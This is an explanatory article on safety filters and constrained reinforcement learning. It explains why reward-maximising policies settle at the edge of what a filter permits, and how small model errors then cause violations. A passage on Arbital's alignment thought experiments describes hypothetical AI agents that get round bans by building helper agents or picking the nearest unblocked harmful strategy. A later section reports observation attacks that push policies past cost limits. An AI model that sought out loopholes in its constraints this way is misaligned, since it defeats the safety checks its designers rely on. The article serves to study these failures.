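# Why policies end up at the edge of a safety filter's permitted region, and what the filter's errors do there

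## What a safety filter permits and the model behind it

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It checks each command before the machine carries it out, and blocks or replaces those it predicts to be unsafe. The controller may be a human pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network. Fighter aircraft already use such filters, and engineers have built others for lane keeping, walking robots and spacecraft collision avoidance. Researchers also use them with systems that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise make some of their errors on real hardware. Aerospace engineers call the approach run time assurance, while computer scientists in formal verification call the filter a shield.

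Every safety filter uses a model to predict what the machine will do next, and that model determines where the filter intervenes.

### Policies, rewards and filters

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The state changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training usually aims for the policy with the highest expected reward (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Most authors discount later rewards, so training maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ slightly below 1.

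Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and its action is how hard it brakes or accelerates. The reward is higher the later the car brakes, as it is when a car is rewarded for fast laps.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why a large penalty for crashing may not make a policy safe: a hand-written reward may miss details that the agent then exploits, and even a correct reward guarantees nothing about the policy that training produces. With a filter, safety no longer depends on the reward. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define the filter as a function that takes the current state and the controller's desired command and returns the command that the machine executes. The executed command must keep the state within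 the safety limits and, as far as that allows, stay close to the desired command. The filter doesn't need information about the controller's inner workings, so engineers can verify it once and then change the policy without verifying the filter again.

### How a filter intervenes

Some filters remove the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, along with a variant that waits for the choice and corrects it only if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe a software version in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, the program computes the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The user sets a threshold δ, and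 in each state the agent may choose only among the actions whose risk is at most δ. The sample code sets δ to 0.05 and computes risk over the next 15 steps. If no action passes, the shield offers the least risky ones, even though their risk is above δ.

Other filters leave the policy's commands unchanged until the last moment, then hand control to a simple backup controller. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter simulates one step of the desired command and checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to a known safe condition from there. If it could, the command passes; otherwise the backup takes over. For the car, the backup is full braking.

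The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 works this way. Its backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and in May 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The system intervenes late by design. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they were no longer willing to continue. From their choices, the designers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

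Backup filters differ in how thoroughly they search for that last moment. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the backup would work after one more control interval, while gatekeeper looks for the latest switching time within its horizon that still ends safely. The paper proves that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

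A filter can also replace an unsafe action by the nearest permitted one. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its boundary. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where u is the command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large, and the state may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, so does the allowed speed of approach, and at h = 0 the state may not move outward at all. The car would feel the brakes come on gradually where a backup filter would slam them. Krasowski and colleagues point out a side effect on learning. Every unsafe proposal lands on the boundary of the permitted actions, so the agent tries those actions far more often than the ones in the interior.

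### A limit on expected cost

Much of the experimental work on safe reinforcement learning uses no filter at all. It uses a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps: states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a separate signal, the cost, and asks for the policy that does the following:

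maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost at that step and d is the cost limit. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) say that the reward is for the task and the cost is for safety.

This approach blocks no single action. Krasowski and colleagues classify it as a soft constraint because the agent can still try every action in every state, and they warn that it can be unsafe in training, especially early on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object that such methods guarantee the constraint only in expectation, which they consider unsuitable where safety is critical. For example, if a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit is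 0.01 without discounting, a policy that crashes the car in one run out of a hundred meets the constraint exactly, and nothing intervenes to prevent that crash.

This approach is attractive because the agent learns about safety from experience, so the designer needs no model of the machine. But the training algorithm still has to check whether a policy stays within the limit, typically using an estimate of future cost learned from data. That estimate serves the same purpose as a filter's model and can be wrong in the same ways.

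### The true safe set and the permitted region

A state can be unsafe before anything bad has happened. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule but which no action can save. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before anything looks abnormal. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this need to act early as the basic problem of safety-critical control and applies it to conversation. In its hypothetical example, a filter changes an AI system's instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user follows the instruction.

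The true safe set, which control theorists call the viability kernel, is therefore the set of states from which harm can in fact still be avoided. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is in the true safe set when the wall is at least that far away. Here a is the braking rate the car actually achieves on that road. If the wall is any closer, the car may not have hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues shade such states purple in their diagram.

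A filter has no access to the real a, so it relies on a filter model, which is whatever it uses to predict consequences. Hobbs and colleagues use equations of motion. Alshiekh and colleagues, and Pranger and Könighofer, use a simplified map of the environment that keeps only the features relevant to safety. Goodall and Belardinelli fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, to data the agent gathers as it goes. A learned classifier can also serve as the filter model.

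The permitted region is the set of states and actions that the filter allows, based on the model's estimate of what is safe. The edge is the boundary of this region, where the filter is about to intervene. The permitted region is easily confused with the true safe set, because when a paper treats its equations as exact, the first does lie inside the second. Hobbs and colleagues start with that assumption and later drop it, noting that real systems rarely, if ever, match their models exactly.

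### If the model is right

The safety proof behind these filters rests on three conditions. The system starts inside the permitted region, every state in the region has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another state in the region. Under these conditions, the system never leaves the region, whatever the policy proposes. Krasowski and colleagues prove their version by induction in a couple of lines.

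The second supposition is the difficult one, because "leads to another state in the region" is a prediction made by the filter model. If the real car stops less quickly than the modelled one, the step from one permitted state to the next can fail, and the proof does not cover what follows. The guarantee of safety is therefore conditional on the model being right. Hobbs and colleagues state that when the deviation from the model is significant, the guarantees derived from the model are invalid.

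Researchers have weakened the condition in several ways. A filter can predict the set of possible next states, one for each disturbance within some bound, and permit an action only if all of them are acceptable. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that predicts such a set. The model may be much simpler than the real system, as long as it covers everything the real system can do. In their experiments on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, every method that met this requirement was safe. Goodall and Belardinelli's filter instead allows a small chance of failure at each step, and these chances add up to a total ε that the user picks in advance.

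I would not call any of this a way out of the condition, only a better place to put it.

The designer now has to judge correctly how large the error could be. Goodall and Belardinelli assume bounded disturbances, smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated Gaussian process and a backup controller that already works within a known region. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) offers a strict guarantee during and after training when the safety-relevant dynamics are known. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists further conditions that have little to do with physics: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the filter's own optimisation fails.

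### False permits and false refusals

A filter with an imperfect model can allow an unsafe action (a false permit) or block a safe one (a false refusal). Hobbs and colleagues use the older terms "missed detection" and "false alarm", respectively.

Designers who want guarantees try to ensure that the filter's only errors are refusals of safe actions. In Krasowski and colleagues' scheme, the verified actions are a subset of the safe ones, so the filter may reject a harmless action but never passes a harmful one, again provided that the model covers the real system's behaviour. Some of these refusals come from the filter's design and would remain even with a perfect model. Kim and colleagues note that a backup filter tests whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, so it can refuse an action even though the policy's own plan might have been safe. For example, a filter whose backup manoeuvre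 is braking may stop a car that was about to steer round an obstacle, because going any further would have left too little room to brake.

Operators notice at once when a safety filter's refusals interfere with their work. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". The priorities are reversed for lift doors, because a needless reopening does little harm and failing to detect a passenger can do a lot. Where interference is a serious problem, designers are under steady pressure to make the permitted region as large as the model justifies, which leaves less room for the model to be wrong.

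The car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, and its backup filter applies full braking at the last moment its model allows. The model assumes a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the filter lets the car wait until 25 m remain. The actual deceleration is 7 m/s², perhaps because the tyres are worn, so the car needs 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 28.6 m to stop. The filter therefore gives a false permit when it lets the car continue without braking between 28.6 m and 25 m from the wall.

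Beyond 28.6 m, waiting to brake is safe, and the filter correctly permits it. Between 28.6 m and 25 m, every permission to keep going is a false permit. A policy that brakes early is never affected by this error, but the reward for late braking pushes the policy towards braking in this range.

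## Why the best permitted policy lies at the edge

Braking later earns the car more reward, so its best option under the filter is to brake at exactly 25 m. Braking at 24 m would earn more, but the filter doesn't permit it.

The same reasoning extends to more complicated machines if three premises hold. Some forbidden behaviour must earn more reward than anything the filter permits. The policy must be able to move gradually towards that behaviour. And training must find the best permitted policy, or come close.

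### Limits that bind and limits that don't

Let x be the distance from the wall at which the car starts to brake, and let the reward be 100 − x. The filter requires x ≥ 25. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the limit to the reward with a weight λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier:

100 − x + λ(x − 25).

At the best permitted x, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives λ = 1. A further condition, complementary slackness, requires that λ(x − 25) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either λ = 0 and the limit makes no difference, or x = 25 and the solution lies exactly on the limit. In the latter case the limit is an active constraint. (Both factors can be zero if the reward happens to peak exactly at the limit, but that is a coincidence.)

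The multiplier is also a price. With λ = 1, moving the limit from 25 m to 24 m raises the reward by 1.

Now suppose the reward accounts for the passengers' comfort and equals −(x − 40)². It peaks at 40 m, so the 25 m limit has no effect and λ = 0. If ice on the road raises the filter's limit to 45 m, the car brakes at 45 m and λ = 10. Relaxing the limit to 44 m raises the reward from −25 to −16. The gain is 9 rather than 10 because λ is the rate of gain at 45 m, and that rate falls as x nears 40.

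For a policy with a cost limit d, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding expression as

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where J_R is the expected total reward of the policy π and J_C its expected total cost. Training improves the policy for the current λ and updates λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

with a small step size η. If the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises and cost carries a heavier penalty. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, and once it reaches zero the policy trains on reward alone. The procedure can settle only where the cost equals the limit, or where λ is zero and the cost is no higher than the limit. That is complementary slackness again. In effect, this widely used method responds to an unspent cost allowance by making cost cheaper.

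### Tempting policies

Whether a cost limit is active depends on the policies that exceed it. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as feasible if its expected cost is within the limit, and optimal if no other feasible policy earns more reward. A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the optimal one, and a problem is tempting if it has such a policy.

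Their Lemma 1 is that every tempting policy breaks the constraint. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a tempting policy within the limit would be feasible and earn more than the best feasible policy. The more substantive Lemma 2 is that, in a tempting problem, the optimal policy's expected cost exactly equals the limit.

The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose that the optimal policy leaves part of its cost allowance unspent, and take any tempting policy. Before each episode, toss a biased coin to decide which of the two to follow, and keep to that choice until the episode ends. Set the probability of following the tempting policy to

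p = (limit − cost of the feasible policy) / (cost of the tempting policy − cost of the feasible policy).

For example, suppose the limit is 10. The feasible policy has an expected cost of 6 and an expected reward of 100, while the tempting policy has an expected cost of 26 and an expected reward of 140. Then p = (10 − 6)/(26 − 6) = 0.2. The mixture has an expected cost of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26 = 10, which is exactly the limit, and an expected reward of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 140 = 108, so the feasible policy wasn't optimal. Mixing in the tempting policy raises the reward whenever the feasible policy's expected cost is below the limit, so an optimal policy must use the whole allowance.

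If we can mix only these two policies, each extra unit of allowed cost raises the best reward by (140 − 100)/(26 − 6) = 2 units, so the multiplier is 2. Raising the limit to 11 raises the best reward to 110. At a limit of 26, the tempting policy becomes feasible on its own, and raising the limit further does not increase the reward.

The coin toss requires a policy with memory, because the policy has to remember the result for the whole episode. Liu and colleagues enlarge the class of policies to allow this, then remark that doing so is unnecessary in most environments, because the rewards and costs that ordinary policies can achieve form a connected set. But connectedness ensures only that some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly 10, and that policy may not earn the most.

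Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result without the coin for problems with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which is the share of (discounted) time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. The average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a policy that needs no memory and randomises afresh at each step, so the mixing argument still applies. If every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost breaks the limit, then every optimal feasible policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit.

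The theorem applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one. For example, a controller that can only run one of two fixed programs, and cannot randomise between them, would have to choose the program that uses 6 of the permitted units and leaves 4 unused.

The limit still applies only to the average over episodes. If one policy in the example always has a cost of 6 and the other always has a cost of 26, one in five episodes of the mixture has a cost 2.6 times the limit of 10. *Saute RL* (2022) reports large differences between episodes on a simulated driving task called Car Goal. Training with constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method, produced a mean cost of 16.75 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 53, and the worst hundredth at least 73.

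### Three different edges

Lemma 2 places the optimal policy at the cost limit, but it doesn't show that the policy lies at the edge of a filter's permitted region. That edge can be a boundary between states or, within one state, a boundary between actions.

A policy can sit exactly on its cost limit while staying far from any dangerous state. Suppose a delivery car incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends above 20 m/s, with a limit of 10 per trip, and is rewarded for arriving early. Its best policy uses all ten seconds, and it may use them on a straight road with no obstacles within half a kilometre. In that case, the cost limit is active, but a filter that monitors the distance to obstacles never comes close to intervening. Conversely, if only a crash incurs a cost, a car that stops 10 cm from a wall on every run has a cost of zero.

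The cost limit and the boundary in state space coincide only when the cost measures closeness to that boundary. Designers of benchmarks and real systems often choose such a cost, but this assumption doesn't follow from Lemma 2.

With a filter, the argument must be made separately for each state. Suppose that in some state the filter blocks the most valuable action, and that the value of the other actions falls steadily with their distance from it. Then the best permitted action is on the boundary of the permitted set. If the policy chooses from a short list, there may be no action near that boundary. For example, if the available actions have risks of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.2, a shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 permits nothing riskier than 0.03.

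When a filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one, the replacement lies on the boundary of the permitted region, as Krasowski and colleagues noted. This happens whatever the reward is. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the barrier filter in which the correction is just large enough to meet dh/dt ≥ −α(h) with equality, even if the policy is untrained and its commands are random.

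This can happen well inside the permitted region. Suppose a warehouse cart's command is its speed, h is its distance from the edge in metres, and α(h) is 0.5h. At 10 m from the edge, the cart may approach at up to 5 m/s. If the policy commands 6 m/s, the filter reduces it to 5 m/s. The cart's action is then on the boundary of what the filter allows, although the cart is still 10 m from the edge.

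### How a barrier filter lets the policy approach

It won't have 10 m to spare for long. If the policy keeps pushing towards the edge, the filter corrects every command to the fastest permitted approach, so that with a constant α

dh/dt = −αh, and hence h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt).

The cart's distance from the edge shrinks exponentially, halving about every 1.4 seconds when α = 0.5 per second. If the cart starts 10 m from the edge, it is 82 cm away after 5 seconds and 7 cm away after 10. It never reaches the edge, but it spends about 85% of a one-minute episode within 10 cm of it.

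No policy can get closer than this curve by time t, because the filter permits no faster approach at any distance. A gentler policy that always commands 1 m/s covers the first 8 m without interference, then follows the same exponential over the last 2 m. Engineers can choose a smaller α to slow the approach, but the cart still ends up at the edge as long as the policy keeps commanding it forward. A backup filter doesn't slow the approach, so the machine reaches the edge sooner and at speed.

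A controller can push a machine to the edge even when nothing rewards danger. Chen and colleagues study controllers that would steer a machine safely to its target if there were no obstacles, and show that adding a barrier filter can make the machine come to rest somewhere else. At rest, dh/dt is zero, and wherever the filter is correcting the command, dh/dt equals −α(h). Both can hold only if h = 0, so the machine stops exactly on the edge. For example, when a robot heads for a target directly behind a pillar, the filter cancels its motion towards the pillar, and the controller never commands any sideways motion. Chen and colleagues tuned the controller and the filter together, and in simulated obstacle courses this could remove the resting points that attract the robot from nearby. When an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe region, though, the best possible result is one unstable resting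 point, from which a slight nudge frees the machine.

### Earlier versions in alignment theory

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, described similar behaviour before most of the work above. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an online encyclopaedia article last edited by Yudkowsky (2016), hypothesises that for most goals people might give an advanced AI system, the highest-scoring solution is a "weird extreme". In its main example, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. The designer then forbids it from moving more than 50 kg of material, so the agent uses its 50 kg to build other agents, which flood the workshop.

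The article explains this with computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. A weight limit on the agent's own movements leaves its helpers' movements unconstrained, so the helpers move the excess weight.

Arbital's companion article, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, describes how a system whose programmers penalise its best option may next choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty. In the article's example, an AI system whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. After a ban on heroin it turns to cocaine, and after a ban on known drugs it sets out to invent a new one. A later post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, treats the ban as a constraint on reward maximisation, which is very close to the problem that Liu and colleagues analyse. The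 post's explanation for the pattern is that the banned behaviour probably had a high value.

A barrier filter computes the nearest unblocked action at every step, so we don't have to hypothesise it. By contrast, Lemma 2 shows that a policy that maximises reward under a cost limit lies on that limit, but the policy may behave quite differently from the tempting one.

The two articles offer thought experiments, and Arbital states when the pattern should fail. In noughts and crosses, a program that may not play in the centre finds no other square that works almost like the centre, because the board is small enough to check completely. The argument applies only when the domain has so many alternatives that nobody can list everything near the banned option, and when the description of harm is incomplete. If the ban covers everything harmful, the nearest unblocked strategy is harmless.

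A commenter, addressed as Paul in a reply, accepts most of this but doubts its importance. He thinks people are unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed". But people do build constrained reinforcement learning systems, which have much the same structure. His objection is strongest where designers cannot write down what they care about. They can write down a stopping distance, at least approximately, so for physical machines the question becomes how good the approximation is.

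### Where the argument fails

Many tasks have no tempting policy. Liu and colleagues set these aside because they reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy with the highest reward is already safe enough, so the cost signal adds nothing to training. Whether a task has a tempting policy depends on the limit, so a designer can remove the temptation by raising the limit far enough. The car with the comfort reward has no tempting policy on a dry road, because it brakes at 40 m whether or not a filter would stop it at 25 m.

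The reward gained by accepting more safety cost can also be small. In the Car Goal results from *Saute RL*, an agent trained with no safety constraint earned a reward of 2.96 at a mean cost of 19.88, while the paper's method earned 2.81 at a mean cost of 0.22. The unconstrained agent therefore gained less than 0.01 of reward per unit of extra cost, and the gap in reward is small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.45. When extra cost brings so little reward, the pull towards the limit may be too weak to detect among the other effects of training.

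Engineers and mathematicians have different instincts about how common interior optima are. Cook, in *Akin’s eighth law of spacecraft design says*, quotes the maxim that in nature the optimum is almost always "in the middle somewhere", and contrasts it with linear programming, where a linear objective under linear constraints has its best point at a corner. Both ideas apply to the car. Its reward can curve as a function of braking distance and peak in the middle. But expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, however complicated the physics, so Fan and colleagues' theorem needs no assumption about the shape of the reward. A curved reward can remove the temptation, but if a tempting policy remains, the curve doesn't keep the optimal policy away from the cost limit.

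The best permitted policy can more easily lie away from the boundary in state space, because there may be no options between the safe and unsafe ones. If a filter blocks the short cut across a frozen lake, the best remaining route may follow the shore, or it may be a motorway ten kilometres away. A car on the motorway is far from the edge, even though the short cut would still earn more reward. A car also does best to keep some distance from the edge if it loses reward whenever the filter brakes hard and it can't control its speed precisely.

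Experiments contradict the premise that training finds the best policy more often than they contradict the other premises, with costs landing both above and below the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that multiplier-based training oscillates and overshoots the limit. This happens because the update rule for λ adds up past violations. λ keeps rising until the cost has come back down to the limit, and by then the penalty is too heavy. The cost then drops below the limit, λ falls, and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues added terms that respond to the current violation and to its rate of change, and report better performance on a standard benchmark. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between their method and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues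 (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still describe oscillations and frequent violations in both methods.

Other algorithms settle before reaching the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that training is often unstable near the limit and therefore ends with worse policies. They add a penalty that grows as the policy nears the limit. Fan and colleagues compared three algorithms on a simulated navigation task, and two of them, CRPO and ESPO, settled well inside the limit.

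Fan and colleagues treat that gap as a defect, and one of their measures of success is how close a policy's cost is to the limit. Their own algorithm pushes the cost up when it is below the limit and down when it is above. They prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the cost converges to the limit from either side. In the experiment, their algorithm stayed closest to the limit and earned the most reward, but they tested only one task, and the proof doesn't cover the practical version they ran. Still, their calculation shows that wherever a change to the policy that raises cost also tends to raise reward, using part of the remaining allowance increases reward. Once training has converged to an optimum, the reward gained per unit of cost equals the multiplier.

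The gap that CRPO and ESPO left therefore came from the way those algorithms search, and nobody chose it as a safety margin. An algorithm that searches better will tend to close the gap.

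## What a small model error does at the edge

After enough training, the car in the braking example brakes 25 m from the wall, the last moment its filter permits. The filter assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the worn tyres deliver only 7 m/s². The car's training did not cause this error. A cautious driver in the same car would face it too, but would probably never notice because they would brake earlier.

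Exposure is the harm that model errors cause only because the policy operates near the edge. A learning agent can increase the harm by seeking out places where its filter is wrong, but exposure occurs even without such a search.

### Braking 25 m from the wall

A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d slows from speed v₀ to speed v, where

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

With v₀ = 20 m/s, a = 7 m/s² and d = 25 m, this gives v² = 400 − 350 = 50, so the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A driver who brakes at 35 m stops after 28.6 m, with 6.4 m to spare. That driver would have had 10 m to spare if the tyres had been as good as the model assumes, so the same error only reduces the margin by 3.6 m.

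The impact speed depends on the missing distance s, which is how much more road the car needed than it had:

v = √(2as).

If the car is 10 cm short of the braking distance it needs, it hits the wall at 1.2 m/s. The impact speed is 2.6 m/s if it is half a metre short and 3.7 m/s if it is a metre short. Because impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall, the first half metre adds more than twice as much speed as the second.

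The speed can also be written in terms of the model's error. If the filter waits until the last moment that its assumed braking rate allows, the car arrives at

v = v₀√(1 − actual rate / assumed rate).

If the car's actual braking rate is 1% below the assumed rate, it hits the wall at a tenth of its original speed, which is 2 m/s here. Few people would claim to know a road's grip to within 1%.

### How often an error leads to a violation

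Suppose the filter's estimate of the stopping distance has normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the policy stays a distance m inside the edge. The policy violates the true limit whenever the filter underestimates the stopping distance by more than m. This happens with probability 1 − Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Distance from the edge | Probability of a violation | Average missing distance |
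|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40σ |
| 1σ | 16% | 0.083σ |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.0085σ |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.0004σ |

The last column averages over all runs and counts a run without a violation as zero.

A policy exactly at the edge therefore violates the limit half the time, even though its filter has no bias. A smaller σ makes each violation smaller but leaves the probability at 50%. If σ is 1.5 m, the driver who brakes 10 m early is more than six standard deviations from the limit. The normal curve gives a violation at that distance a probability of about one in a hundred billion, but nobody should take that figure literally, because oil on the road is far more likely to cause a violation.

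If the errors come from differences between cars, the 50% means that half the cars hit the wall on every run and the others never do, so a few test runs would tell them apart. If the errors vary from one run to the next, it means that every car hits the wall on about half its runs. In that case, even a distance of 3σ leaves a 74% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent runs.

### Errors that persist

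A backup filter makes one decisive prediction each time the policy approaches the edge, while a barrier filter corrects the command continuously. An error in the barrier filter's model therefore affects the command for as long as the policy pushes against the edge.

Take the warehouse cart again, with h its distance from the edge in metres and α = 0.5 per second. The floor slopes slightly, so the cart rolls towards the edge 5 cm/s faster than the filter predicts. Call this constant error δ. The policy keeps commanding the cart forward, and the filter reduces each command to what it predicts to be the fastest permitted approach. The true distance then follows

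dh/dt = −αh − δ,

with the solution

h(t) = (h(0) + δ/α)e^(−αt) − δ/α.

The exponential term decays to zero and leaves h = −δ/α. For the cart, that is −0.05/0.5 = −0.1, so it settles 10 cm beyond the edge. If it starts 10 m away, it crosses the edge after about 9 seconds, whereas with a correct model it would never cross.

The filter still limits how far the cart drifts outside the permitted region. Uncorrected, a drift of 5 cm/s would carry the cart 3 m in a minute. But once h is negative, the barrier condition requires the cart to move back, and 10 cm outside the region the commanded retreat exactly cancels the drift. This works only if the filter keeps operating outside the region and the cart can return, which it could not do after rolling off a loading dock.

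The formula also implies that a gentler filter allows a larger violation. Lowering α to 0.1 slows the approach, but the same drift then leaves the cart 50 cm beyond the edge. Raising α shrinks the violation, but the cart then approaches faster and has to brake harder, which the motors may not be able to do.

A policy that aims for a spot 2 m inside the edge meets the same slope. If it corrects its position as strongly as the filter does, the drift pushes it the same 10 cm off its target, and it comes to rest 1.9 m from the edge.

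### Errors in a learned cost estimate

When the limit is on expected cost, a policy can exceed its budget without crossing any physical boundary. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) derives a bound on how far an error in a learned cost estimate can push the total above that budget.

The ProSh filter begins each episode with a budget for expected discounted cost. A neural network called a critic estimates, for each state and action, the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after taking that action. If the policy's choice of actions would exceed the budget, the filter mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the expected cost is within the budget. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions.

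At each step the filter relies on the critic twice, once for the current action and once for the state that follows. Each estimate can be off by Δ, so up to 2Δ of cost can go uncounted per step. Adding this up with discounting gives

2Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2Δ/(1 − γ).

The expected cost can exceed the budget by at most this amount. The paper also gives the multiplier as 2γ/(1 − γ) and, in a remark, as γ/(1 − γ), but the proof in its appendix supports the versions with the factor of 2. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the multiplier is about 400. A critic whose error never exceeds 0.01 could therefore, in the worst case, let the expected cost exceed the budget by 4, and the cost limit in four of the six tasks is 10.

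The cart's overshoot and the ProSh bound are each an error per unit of time multiplied by a length of time, 1/α = 2 seconds for the cart and 1/(1 − γ) = 200 steps for ProSh. The cart does end up at −δ/α, but the ProSh bound is a maximum, reached only if the critic errs towards permission by the maximum amount at every step. Δ also covers states and actions that the policy never visits, so in a continuous environment no finite number of tests can establish it.

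Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks with three random seeds each. Its average cost was generally below the limit, though in two tasks only after a short initial period, and in one of the hardest tasks the spread between seeds crossed the limit. The experiments measured cost and reward but not Δ, so they don't show whether the critic was accurate or its errors cancelled out.

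Such bounds can be loose. Another bound in the paper covers the noise that the agent adds to its actions to explore. If one action in a hundred is noise and no step costs more than 1, this bound allows an extra cost of about 134, while the highest possible discounted cost is 200.

### Small errors in what the policy observes

Liu and colleagues measured how small errors affect policies trained under a cost limit. They perturbed the policy's observations, giving it slightly wrong numbers for its position and speed, and left the simulated world unchanged. Their experiments had no filter. A filter with a wrong model makes its error later, when it predicts what an action will do. The two cases are alike only in that the machine acts on a slightly wrong distance from the limit.

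The experiments used two tasks and three simulated robots: a car, a drone and a legged robot called Ant. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for covering distance between two boundary lines. Each step outside the lines adds 1 to the episode's cost, as does each step above a speed limit. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The cost limit was 5 per episode. Liu and colleagues trained the policies with the multiplier method that Stooke and colleagues improved, using five random seeds, and ran each policy for 50 episodes under each kind of perturbation. A perturbation could change each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

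Random noise can produce any observation within that range. Of the two strongest attacks, one searches the range for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimated future cost, and the other does the same for reward. The table gives the mean cost per episode for policies with no special training.

| Task | No perturbation | Random noise | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
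|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.66 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 20.53 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 2.24 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 29.56 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 14.26 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 4.86 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

The random noise results matter most for judging exposure, because random noise isn't chosen to cause violations. It still pushed the cost above the limit of 5 in four of the six tasks, and only the Ant robots stayed within the limit. The directed attacks did far more damage, causing almost one violation per step in Car-Run's 200-step episodes.

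To have this effect, a small perturbation must do more than change the policy's actions a lot. An attack called AMAD picks the observation that changes the policy's action most, in any direction, but acts only in states with a high estimated cost. It raised the cost in Car-Run to just 3.7. Random noise did more harm, probably because it acted at every step.

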